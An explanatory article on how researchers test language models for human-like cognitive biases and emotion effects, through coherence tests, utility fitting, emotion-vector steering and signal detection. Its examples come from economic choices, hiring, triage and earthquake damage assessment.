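# Human-like bias and emotion-driven judgement in language models used for hiring, healthcare and economic decisions

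## What counts as a human-like bias or an emotion-driven judgement in a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a vast body of mostly human writing. Employers, hospitals and financial firms have begun to use these models as decision engines, treating their output as decisions or as recommendations to act on. Psychologists and economists have studied errors in human judgement for some fifty years, and researchers now run many of their experiments on models. These researchers look for cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement. They also look for the influence of emotion, which is a measurable change in the output when something emotional enters the prompt or the model's internal workings.

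Bias is systematic, unlike random error. A model shows random error if it scores the same CV at 6, 8 and 7 on three runs, and bias if it scores the CV lower whenever the applicant has a certain kind of name.

Suppose a recruiter pastes forty applications into a language model and asks for a shortlist. The shortlist is biased if changing an applicant's name moves that applicant on or off it. Now suppose the recruiter begins the request with an angry paragraph about the last person in the job, who quit after a month. If fewer applicants pass as a result, the anger has changed the outcome, even though none of the applicants caused it. The model may still treat all forty alike, but it has changed its decision criterion, the amount of evidence it requires before accepting someone.

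A nurse in an emergency department enters a patient's symptoms into a language model and asks for a triage level, the urgency rating used to decide who waits. The model might show a human-like bias by staying close to the referral note's first guess of indigestion after test results point to the heart. It might make an emotion-driven judgement by rating the case one level more urgent when the patient describes the symptoms in a panic than when the patient describes the same symptoms calmly.

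*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic example, a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average. A biased chooser might switch answers when the same payoffs are worded as losses, and an emotion-driven one might refuse the gamble because the prompt mentioned fear.

### The standards

Whether any of these answers is a mistake depends on the standard, and no single standard covers hiring, healthcare and economic decisions. For economic choices, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the traditional definition of rationality, which requires preferences that fit expected utility and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule.

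Expected value is the average payoff of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over how much each outcome is worth to the chooser. A person who badly needs $5 today can therefore turn down the $10 gamble without making an error. Expected utility rules out incoherent preferences through four conditions. First, the chooser can compare any two options. Second, a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Third, mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which one the chooser prefers. Fourth, no outcome is so good or so bad that every change in its probability, however small, decides the choice.

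A framing effect is a change in decision caused by wording when the facts are the same. Bini and colleagues illustrate it with two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to people in the 1970s. In the first, the participant has just received $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In the second, the participant has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble, even though the final sums are the same in both questions: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

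Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief, given how likely the belief was to be true beforehand. For example, a disease might affect 10 patients in 1,000, and a test might detect 9 of those 10 but also give a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Only 9 of the 108 patients who test positive have the disease, so a positive result means about an 8% chance of disease. Anyone who answers 90% has not accounted for how rare the disease is.

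In hiring and medicine, equal cases should also receive equal treatment, which neither rule requires. The usual check is a counterfactual audit, in which auditors change one irrelevant detail, such as a name, and see whether the decision changes. The audit depends on choosing a detail that is irrelevant to the case at hand. A patient's sex, for example, is relevant to some diagnoses but not to a broken finger.

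A judge can fail one of these standards and pass the others. The $1,000 and $2,000 questions involve no false belief, since they give every probability. A screening tool that underrates all applicants by the same margin makes inaccurate estimates but treats equally qualified applicants the same. A lender that has accurate default statistics for each neighbourhood and consistently seeks profit could satisfy both economic standards and still charge two equally reliable borrowers different rates because of their addresses.

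Even within economics, whether a choice counts as irrational can depend on what the researcher assumes people want. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer is irrational if only money counts, but Tak and colleagues point out that it becomes rational once the responder's utility includes fairness or self-respect. A study that scores answers by money alone therefore assumes that the responder values neither.

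### Intuition, deliberation and the human pattern

The field began with *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that take little effort and usually work but lead to predictable errors. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles that class. They judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. And they estimate numbers by adjusting from an available figure, usually by too little, which is known as anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 estimated that African countries made up about 45% of United Nations members, while those who had seen it stop at 10 estimated about 25%.

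Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, then offered a rival description of risky choice. In their account, people value gains and losses relative to their current position and pay little attention to their final wealth, which explains the reversal between the $1,000 and $2,000 questions. People also replace stated probabilities with their own decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, as one of the basic phenomena of choice. They also report that people reliably seek risk when offered a small chance of a large prize, or when choosing between a sure loss and a probable larger one.

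Professionals also show cognitive biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) cites a review of 213 medical studies that confirmed biases in 68% of cases.

Many psychologists explain such errors with two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates the idea with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers better odds, 10% against 9%, yet people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. On the standard account, this preference comes from intuition, and only effortful deliberation can correct it.

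De Neys doubts that some answers can be reached only through deliberation. His review finds no solid ground for that assumption, and the experiments that should support it have produced small or unstable effects. In one meta-analysis, limiting people's deliberation raised cooperative choices by an average of 3.1%. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defend a more modest view, in which fast processes produce a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning, which relies heavily on working memory, intervenes. Neither side claims that intuition is always biased or that deliberation is always right.

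This dispute matters for models because many of them have a reasoning mode, which some papers call "thinking", where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This clearly resembles slow deliberation, and experimenters can switch it on and off far more cleanly than they can stop a person from reflecting. But it is still only an analogy, because a model may give the correct answer without the extra text, or write a long chain of reasoning that justifies a poor one.

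### What emotion does to human decisions

Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, divide emotions by their source. Integral emotion arises from the decision itself, as when someone feels anxious about a risky investment and picks a safer one. Incidental emotion comes from something else and carries over into the decision. In a 1983 experiment they describe, people who had read distressing newspaper stories gave higher estimates of deaths from various causes, whether or not the stories concerned those causes. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, notes that people often misattribute incidental emotion to whatever they are judging.

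Integral emotion is harder to classify as an error because it can help or harm a decision. Fear of flying can lead a traveller to go by car, which is more dangerous over the same distance. But Lerner and colleagues describe patients with damage to a brain region that integrates emotion and thought. These patients kept choosing the riskier financial option, some to the point of bankruptcy, even though they understood it was a bad one. They seem to have lacked a fear that would have helped them. In the triage case, a patient's terror might likewise be noise or a symptom. Incidental emotion gives experimenters a cleaner test because, by definition, it carries no information about the decision.

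In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and bolder choices. The angry people's estimates were more like those of happy people. Earlier research had sorted emotions by valence, as pleasant or unpleasant, and expected all the unpleasant ones to have similar effects. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* sets out a proposed reason for the difference, which is that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and little control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. Emotion can also change the size of a bias. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw frightened or angry faces before choosing whether to gamble. The frightened faces enlarged the framing effect and the angry ones removed it.

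This benchmark is less solid than its fame suggests. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans. The predicted pattern held for optimism about risks in general but not for risk preference, the part closest to an actual gamble. The replication studied people's lasting emotional dispositions, as a reviewer notes in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), so it did not test induced emotion. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experimental studies of emotions unrelated to the choice and found differences between emotions that only partly fit the theory.

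The best figure for fear comes from *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), which combined 68 independent samples with 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with less risk taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between people. For simple gambles, the kind of task that transfers most easily to a model, the average was nearer 0.14, and results varied widely from study to study.

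### Three meanings of emotion in a model

With models, the word "emotion" covers three different things, and findings about one need not carry over to the others.

The simplest case is emotion in the user's own text. For example, someone asking for financial advice might mention eighteen months without work and an eviction notice. The distress is the user's, and it may well affect what the right answer is.

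A second kind is prompted emotion, which a prompt assigns to the model by telling it to be afraid, giving it a persona, or asking it to become the narrator of a story. Tak and colleagues call their version in-context priming. A model that turns cautious after such an instruction may just be following it by writing what a frightened character would plausibly write.

The third is inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, that correspond to concepts such as "afraid" or "calm". Each of these patterns is called an emotion vector and is a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is present, or add it while the model runs and see what changes. A vector can be active even when neither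 the user nor the prompt expresses emotion. For example, when a user says in a flat tone that they have taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose becomes dangerous.

None of the three implies that a model feels anything. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, says so directly. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on that of emotional humans and driven by internal emotion concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term is too strong, because emotions in living creatures reorganise processing, for instance by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and Claude's representations do not. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that the strongest evidence concerns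 emotion concepts and does not establish complete artificial emotions.

Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence of anything deep, because much simpler representations also carry information about emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words that ignore the surrounding sentence. Averages of these vectors matched stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, against 8.3% for blind guessing, even though the writer of the stories had to avoid naming the emotion. This result does not weaken the evidence that matters for decisions, which comes from interventions where adding an emotion vector to the model's activations changes its choice.

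### When is a bias "human-like"?

Bini and colleagues classify each answer as rational, human-like or neither. Grander and colleagues mark separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is human-like, so a model that is right where most people are wrong can be marked correct but not human-like. That should count as a defect only if the purpose is to simulate people.

Answers that depart from the standard need to be divided further. In the endowment effect, for example, people usually ask more to give up an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. A model might show a gap of about the same size, a much larger gap, or a reversed one, with selling prices below buying prices. Its prices might also depend on something that wouldn't matter to a human seller, such as whether the object is described in a sentence or a table.

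These biases call for different precautions. A human reviewer who shares the model's bias will probably approve the biased judgement. If the model's bias runs opposite to the human one, the usual correction adds to the error. For example, a buyer who routinely marks down inflated asking prices would mark down prices that are already too low. Checklists written for human judges don't cover biases that have no human counterpart.

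Whether a model's bias matches the human one or exaggerates it depends on how a study measures the human bias. Bini and colleagues define the human-like answer as the one most participants gave. If seven in ten people take the sure money and a model takes it in all of a hundred runs, the model counts as a match under this definition, though its behaviour is far more extreme than the group's. The problem is worse for emotion because the human effects are small. A model that refused every gamble once fear was mentioned would be moving in the human direction, but it would resemble hardly any of the samples of frightened people that Wake and colleagues collected.

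## How do experiments separate deliberation from the influence of emotion?

We can't tell from a refusal alone why a language model turned down a gamble. It may have worked out the payoffs and given extra weight to the risk, misread the question, or followed an instruction to sound frightened. Tak and colleagues try to separate these causes by giving models the same questions with reasoning mode on and off, and with and without an incidental emotion. They first check that a model's choices are coherent enough to describe with a formula. They then fit the formula, introduce the emotion and see which fitted numbers change.

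### Testing for coherence

The coherence tests use short questions to check the four conditions behind expected utility. One condition is completeness, the ability to compare any two options. The test for this has the model choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then choose again with the order reversed. The model passes if both answers agree. It can answer "indifferent", but it fails if it says the options are incomparable.

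In the transitivity test, a model chooses between every pair from a set of three options. In one moral set, the options are telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent with the result that someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. To pass, a model that chooses the lie over silence, and silence over the truth, must also choose the lie over the truth.

In the continuity test, the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A coherent chooser switches from the $20 to the gamble once and never switches back, and one who cares only about the average payoff switches at 50%. In the independence test, mixing the same third option into both choices should not change which one the model prefers. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance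 of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

The score is the share of tests that the model passes. In the continuity and independence questions, Tak and colleagues tell the model to maximise its money, so a failure there may reflect bad arithmetic rather than an unstable preference. A pass does not show good judgement either, because a model that always took the smaller sum would pass the completeness and transitivity tests.

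Researchers need to test whether a model's answers are coherent before fitting a utility curve to them, because if the answers depend on the order of the options, the curve doesn't describe the model's preferences. Tak and colleagues therefore base their main estimates on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in reasoning mode, where its answers were more coherent.

The tests also help to interpret an emotional effect. Research on people suggests that emotion may either override deliberation and make choices inconsistent, or change what a person wants while the choices stay consistent. A frightened person, for example, might demand a far better prize before gambling but still choose consistently. A falling coherence score points to the first account, while a stable score with different fitted parameters points to the second.

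### Fitting the choice model

Call the sure sum S, the gamble's prize G and the chance of winning it p. Tak and colleagues describe the choice between them with four formulas:

u(x) = x^ρ

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

ΔU = w(p) × u(G) − u(S)

P(gamble) = σ(τ × ΔU + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Power utility converts money into what it is worth to the chooser, and Prelec probability weighting converts a stated chance into the weight the chooser gives it. The logistic choice rule then takes the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure sum and turns that difference into a probability of gambling.

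In the earlier example, the choice is between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. If ρ is 1 and the chooser treats the 10% chance as exactly 10%, ΔU is the difference in expected value, 10 − 5, so the gamble is better by 5. If ρ is 0.5 instead, worth grows with the square root of money. The gamble is then worth a tenth of 10, or 1, while the sure $5 is worth about 2.24, so the chooser takes the $5. The preference switches at a ρ of about 0.77, so a fairly mild curve is enough to produce a refusal that looks timid.

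Probability weighting can have the opposite effect. For example, suppose α is 0.65 and β is 1. The negative logarithm of 0.1 is about 2.30, which becomes 1.72 when raised to the power 0.65, and e^−1.72 is about 0.18. The chooser therefore treats a 10% chance as though it were about 18%. With the same settings, a 90% chance is treated as about 79%. Raising β lowers every weight. At β = 2, the 10% chance is treated as only about 3%, which would represent deep pessimism in this model.

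The last two parameters describe the choice itself. The slope τ measures how strongly the choice responds to the payoffs, and b is a general leaning towards or away from gambling. With τ at 0.5 and b at 0, an advantage of 5 gives a 92% chance of gambling. If τ drops to 0.1, that chance falls to 62% because the payoffs matter less. If τ stays at 0.5 and b drops to −3, the chance falls to 38% because the chooser is less willing to gamble in general, though it responds to the payoffs as strongly as before. An emotion could lower either parameter, and counting refusals alone would not show which one had changed.

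Separating these numbers takes many questions. Tak and colleagues create 320 basic choices by combining four sure sums, eight probabilities and ten levels of advantage or disadvantage for the gamble, from 15% worse than the sure sum to 15% better. They leave out a 50% probability because models, like people, might treat it as a special number. They also have the model always produce its most likely next word, which removes randomness from the answers. The "probability" of gambling is therefore the share of questions on which the model gambles, not how often it would gamble on one repeated question.

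Even with so many questions, a change in one formula can offset a change in another. Suppose a model is indifferent between $18 for certain and the 10% chance of $100. If ρ is 1, it must be weighting the 10% as 18%, but if ρ is 0.5, the same answer implies a weight of 42%. Tak and colleagues therefore fit the formulas in stages. They first hold ρ at 1 and take probabilities at face value, so that only τ and b can vary, and then estimate weighting and curvature. This keeps the fits manageable, but fear's effect on one quantity may appear as a change in another.

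Losses need a separate set of questions. The model accepts or rejects coin flips that might win G or lose L, with each amount running from $5 to $14. The fitted rule is

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β₁G + β₂L)

where the numbered βs are ordinary regression weights, unrelated to the β in Prelec's formula. The loss-aversion index is λ = −β₂/β₁. If a dollar of possible loss counts twice as much as a dollar of possible gain, λ is 2, and the model needs more than $20 of possible gain to risk $10. A model that simply follows expected value has a λ of 1.

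The intercept β₀ captures a different kind of caution from loss aversion. A model might weigh gains and losses equally but still require an extra $3 to accept any coin flip, which Tak and colleagues compare to an entry fee. If a model rejects all 100 gambles, the method fails because there is no boundary to measure. The most generous gamble offers a $14 gain against a $5 loss, so, ignoring any entry fee, rejecting every gamble shows only that λ is at least 2.8.

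### Introducing the emotion

To prompt fear, for example, Tak and colleagues ask the model to pretend to be a human who feels afraid, and give it statements to express, such as not feeling safe or wanting to hide. They set the emotion's strength with words, from "very low" to "very high". Activation steering instead adds an emotion vector to the model's activations, without changing the prompt.

Prompting and steering produce very different reasoning, even when the answer is the same. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-8B showed no preference between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. When prompted to act afraid, it first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend, then discussed what a scared person would do and chose $100 today because that was certain. Under steering, it wrote that it was shaking, without mentioning pretending, and also chose $100 today. Tak and colleagues call the prompted reasoning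 "thinking about emotion" and the steered reasoning "emotional thinking".

An emotion vector comes from a contrast between texts. At each layer, a model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers feed it fearful texts and neutral ones, average the lists for each group and subtract. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. In a toy model with two numbers per list, averages of (3, 1) for fearful texts and (1, 1) for neutral ones would give a fear vector of (2, 0). Steering then adds the vector v to the model's current state h:

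h′ = h + k × v/‖v‖

Dividing by the vector's length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and k sets the strength. Tak and colleagues use k values of 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B, 80 to 100 for the larger Qwen3 model and 8 to 10 for Olmo 3, so it isn't obvious what "the same amount of fear" would mean across models.

The choice of texts determines what the vector contains. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, use descriptions of real events written by members of the public and rated for emotion by other people. They contrast each emotion with five others instead of with neutral text, which should remove whatever all emotional writing has in common. They also rewrote the descriptions in a uniform style, but some trace of style remains, because a classifier given only the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech picked the right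 emotion 27% of the time, against 17% by chance.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared emotion vectors extracted from stories the model wrote on request with vectors extracted from short passages supplied to it. The stories gave more distinct vectors in all seven comparisons, but Jeong acknowledges that this method partly measures how well a model can write a sad story when asked. How distinct the vectors are also depends on the layer. In one 24-layer model, the average similarity between vectors for different emotions was 0.96 at layer 6 (1 means the same direction), 0.36 at layer 12 and 0.93 at the last layer.

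Those similarities need a baseline, because in some models nearly all activations point in the same direction. In the 24-layer model, neutral factual sentences had an average similarity of 0.81, so 0.36 reflects real structure. In the small Gemma 3 model, their similarity was 0.99. Steering seemed to have enormous effects in that model, but Jeong attributes much of their size to how closely its activations align, not to strong emotion.

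### Checking that the vector carries the emotion

A vector labelled "fear" may not represent fear, so researchers need an independent test. One option is to ask the model what state it is in. Lin and colleagues steered the Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had them choose their current state from seven labels in shuffled order. The fear vector made "fear" the top answer in at most 7 of 88 layers, even at strengths far above those in the main experiment, while the anger vector made "anger" the top answer in up to 29. This is evidence against the fear vector, but it isn't conclusive, since a model could have learned a stock answer to questions about its feelings that steering doesn't change.

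Researchers can also use a separate program to evaluate the steered text. Jeong used an emotion classifier, which found the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases. This is better evidence that the vectors have an emotional effect, but the classifier measures only the tone of the writing, which can change while the model's choices stay the same.

Strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent. Jeong tracked perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and in Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 15 to 1,870 as the steering strength increased tenfold. The steered Qwen3-8B that chose $100 today also produced incoherent text. It repeated its instructions over and over and kept asking which option was "worse", a question that wasn't in the prompt. Its choice may be due as much to this incoherence as to the fear steering.

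Adding an emotion vector can change a model's answers by disturbing the model, so a random-direction control is essential. Experimenters add a random vector of the same length, and any effect it has must come from the disturbance itself. When Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B with step-by-step reasoning, emotion vectors moved answers in economic games by an average of 39% of the available range, while random vectors moved them by 40%.

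The emotion vectors differed from the random ones in the direction they moved the model's choices. When only movement towards what studies of people would predict is counted, the average shift was about 6% of the range with emotion vectors and under 1% with random ones. A study that reported only the size of the changes would have measured mostly noise. Some of the predictions are also uncertain, because where experiments on people were scarce, Lin and colleagues relied on the theory of fear and anger, which the human evidence only partly supports.

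### Caution or accuracy?

Many decisions in hiring and medicine have no sums of money to fit. A screener says yes or no, and an emotion might change the answers by making the screener worse at telling cases apart or by moving its decision criterion. Signal detection theory separates the two. It needs only the hit rate H, the share of true cases that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of other cases that the judge flags by mistake:

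d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is high when hits are common and false alarms are rare. The criterion, c, is high when the judge rarely flags anything.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applied this to photographs of buildings after earthquakes. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, wrote a damage report from the photographs and then chose a green, yellow or red notice, with red meaning unsafe. In the test set, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings (27.0%) and none of the 28 others.

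A false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so Zhou uses a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. H becomes 10.5/38, or 0.276, with a z value of −0.594, and F becomes 0.5/29, or 0.017, with a z value of −2.114. Subtracting the second z value from the first gives a d′ of 1.52, and negating half their sum gives a c of 1.35. By this measure, the model could tell unsafe buildings from the rest reasonably well, but it classified a building as unsafe only when the evidence was very strong.

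Zhou computed the fear vector from photographs of frightening scenes, subtracting the vector for neutral ones. A vector built from pictures of disasters might detect rubble instead of fear, so Zhou screened the images for damage, conflict and similar content, which removed 45% of the fear pictures. Zhou finalized the vector before using it on any test building.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | Criterion c | Discrimination d′ |
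|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.354 | 1.521 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | −0.161 | 1.028 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | 2.168 | −0.107 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.904 | 0.922 |

The fear vector made the model more willing to call buildings unsafe without making it better at recognising which ones were. The model flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, but it also wrongly gave red notices to 10 buildings. Its decision criterion shifted by −1.515 towards answering "unsafe", while its discrimination between safe and unsafe buildings fell by 0.493. A happiness vector at the same strength raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged by less than 3 percentage points.

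The criterion shift is robust, but a single false alarm by the unsteered model would have nearly erased the fall in discrimination. The unsteered model's d′ would then have been about 1.03, almost exactly the figure under fear, while the criterion would still have moved by about 1.27. The random vector lowered discrimination more than the fear vector did, so the fall is not specific to fear.

Another comparison suggests that criterion and discrimination are less independent here than they should be in theory, and that the baseline d′ of 1.52 overstates how well the model tells buildings apart. The model also assigns a probability to each notice, and Zhou lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until it issued 38 red notices, as many as it had issued under fear. In theory, changing the threshold should leave d′ at 1.52, but it fell to 0.53, well below the 1.03 that the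 model reached under fear. Zhou takes this as an argument for steering the model rather than just changing the threshold.

The experiment covers one model and 65 buildings. It also can't separate the effect of fear from that of unpleasantness in general. The sadness vectors would have provided that comparison, but they left the model unable to do the emotion-recognition task used to test them.

### Where the emotion enters

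The two-stage design let Zhou steer each stage separately. Applying the fear vector only while the model wrote its damage report produced an effect 94% as large as steering both stages. Steering only the final choice, with the report held fixed, had almost no effect. Average damage ratings rose whether Zhou added or subtracted the fear vector, but the final notices moved in opposite directions, so higher ratings alone don't explain the effect.

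Tak and colleagues ran a similar check on money choices. They steered the model only while it wrote out its reasoning, stopping before the answer, and in several tasks its choices shifted about as much as with steering throughout. Both results suggest that emotion affects the written reasoning and the answer follows from it, rather than emotion affecting only the final answer. Turning on reasoning mode therefore doesn't separate deliberation from emotion. Some studies try to trace this kind of route with mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether an emotion changes a judgement by first changing something else, such as how harmful an act seems.

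### Recall, wording and obedience

Language models were probably trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, so a model that rejects unfair offers when sad may be repeating a published finding about sad people. Tak and colleagues concede that this could explain why their results for the ultimatum game were so consistent. To address the problem, they rewrote the famous stories, and the emotional effects became less stable in tasks that used the new versions. They suggest that the rewritten stories left more room for interpretation. The original effects could equally have been more stable because the models recognized the stories, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

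Lin and colleagues moved the standard games into new settings, including the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and a range of ordinary jobs. They also removed emotional words from the answer options. A capable model might still recognise a game by its structure, which these changes leave intact. Gambles with arbitrary sums reduce this risk, since no published answer exists for a 45% chance of $47. But a model could still have learned that fear makes people cautious, and new numbers wouldn't stop it from applying that.

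Wording is easier to control, at least in principle. Tak and colleagues vary the phrasing and shuffle the options, and Zhou compares the probabilities of three fixed answers so that a change of phrasing isn't mistaken for a change of decision. But shuffling can mislead on its own. In one task, the model chooses between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. One version of Olmo 3 largely followed the order of the options, but because that order was shuffled, it picked each urn about half the time and its choices looked neutral and rational. The researchers discovered this failure to do the task only when they looked at the answers by position.

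The most damaging objection to prompted emotion is that the model may simply be obeying the instruction to act emotional. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between saving one life for certain and taking an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The action saves more people whatever happens, so caution is no reason to refuse it. When prompted to be afraid, the model correctly calculated that the action would save 3.5 lives on average and wrote that it was the better option. It then chose to save one life, giving as its reason that it had been told to pretend to be afraid.

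Tak and colleagues largely accept the point. In their reading, a prompted model applies a folk theory of what emotions do to people, while steering comes closer to simulating the emotional state itself. They propose making the emotion less conspicuous in future experiments, because emotions sway people more when the source isn't obvious, and an instruction to feel fear makes the source obvious. The distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on the output. If a persona in the prompt makes a loan assistant refuse good applicants, the applicants lose out whether or not the model was just obeying the prompt. But the distinction matters a great deal for any claim that models share human emotional biases.

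Steering avoids the instruction but only partly answers the objection. A vector built from frightened people's writing might push a model to write like a frightened narrator, and once the model has written "I'm shaking", it can reason from those words just as it would from a prompt. The building experiment is harder to explain this way because its vector came from pictures, its prompts did not mention feelings, and the model only had to describe cracks and leaning walls.

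## Do models make sound economic choices when no emotion is introduced?

Without an induced emotion, language models make their soundest economic choices when the question states every sum and probability. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode chose between gambles described this way almost exactly by expected value, even though the prompts gave it no goal. A model that chooses this way would take a 60% chance of $175 (worth $105 on average) over a certain $100, but would refuse a 60% chance of $158 (worth about $95). The fitted utility curve was almost straight, and the probability weights were close to the stated probabilities. The loss-aversion index was about 1, meaning that a possible loss counted about as much as an equal gain.

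### Unknown odds, prices and delays

Qwen3-4B did worse when the odds were missing, as when models chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Drawing red wins the same prize from either urn, and nothing suggests that red is rarer in the unknown mixture, so a chooser who cares only about expected value has no reason to avoid it. Qwen3-4B usually avoided it, and most of the other models almost always did, far more often than people typically do.

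Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Because both urns offer the same prize, the test can't show how strong the preference is. A model with a slight preference for known odds would give the same answer as one that would give up half the prize to get them.

Tak and colleagues also asked the models for buying and selling prices for ordinary objects such as a mug or a travel umbrella. On average, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 for an item but sell it for $5.17, a loss of $2.72 on each item bought and then resold. Every model in the study showed this reversal of the endowment effect.

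One possible reason is that "selling" suggests the owner wants to get rid of the item. When Tak and colleagues said this outright, the selling price fell to $3.84. When the item was an unexpected gift that somebody had asked to buy, the price was $4.13. The wording affected the price, but neither version closed the gap. They also suggest that training models to be helpful makes them trade generously, asking too little when they sell and paying too much when they buy. That would fit both the low selling prices and the high buying prices, but it remains a conjecture.

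The strangest result came from choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $11 today or $25 in a week. Anyone who dislikes waiting should require a bigger premium for a longer delay, but Qwen3-4B's choices implied a smaller one. The larger Qwen3-8B got the direction right, with reasoning mode on or off, although it discounted short delays very little. Most of the other models did not show the expected pattern. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that models in earlier studies discounted future rewards more steeply than people do.

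So a model from the same family, twice the size, corrected one error but still made another. A result from Qwen3-4B alone is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models a bank would use, but assuming that size removes every fault would be just as unsafe.

### Preferences and beliefs in larger, older models

Bini and colleagues tested larger models, but these dated from 2022 to 2024. In each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, they compared a large advanced model with a smaller version and a predecessor, for twelve models in total. Each model answered each of sixteen classic questions 100 times, and the researchers classified every answer as rational, human-like or "other".

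Six of the questions concern preferences. The first, the pair about $1,000 and $2,000, tests for a framing effect. The second tests loss aversion. The third tests whether the model gives small probabilities too much weight, a tendency that makes both lottery tickets and insurance attractive. The others cover narrow framing (judging each gamble alone when the combined result matters), ambiguity aversion, and hyperbolic discounting (being more impatient about a delay that starts today than about an equal delay that starts later). The table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four large advanced models.

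| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses worded differently | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Small probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

A zero here doesn't always mean the model answered rationally. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers every time on loss aversion, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave a rational or human-like answer on small probabilities.

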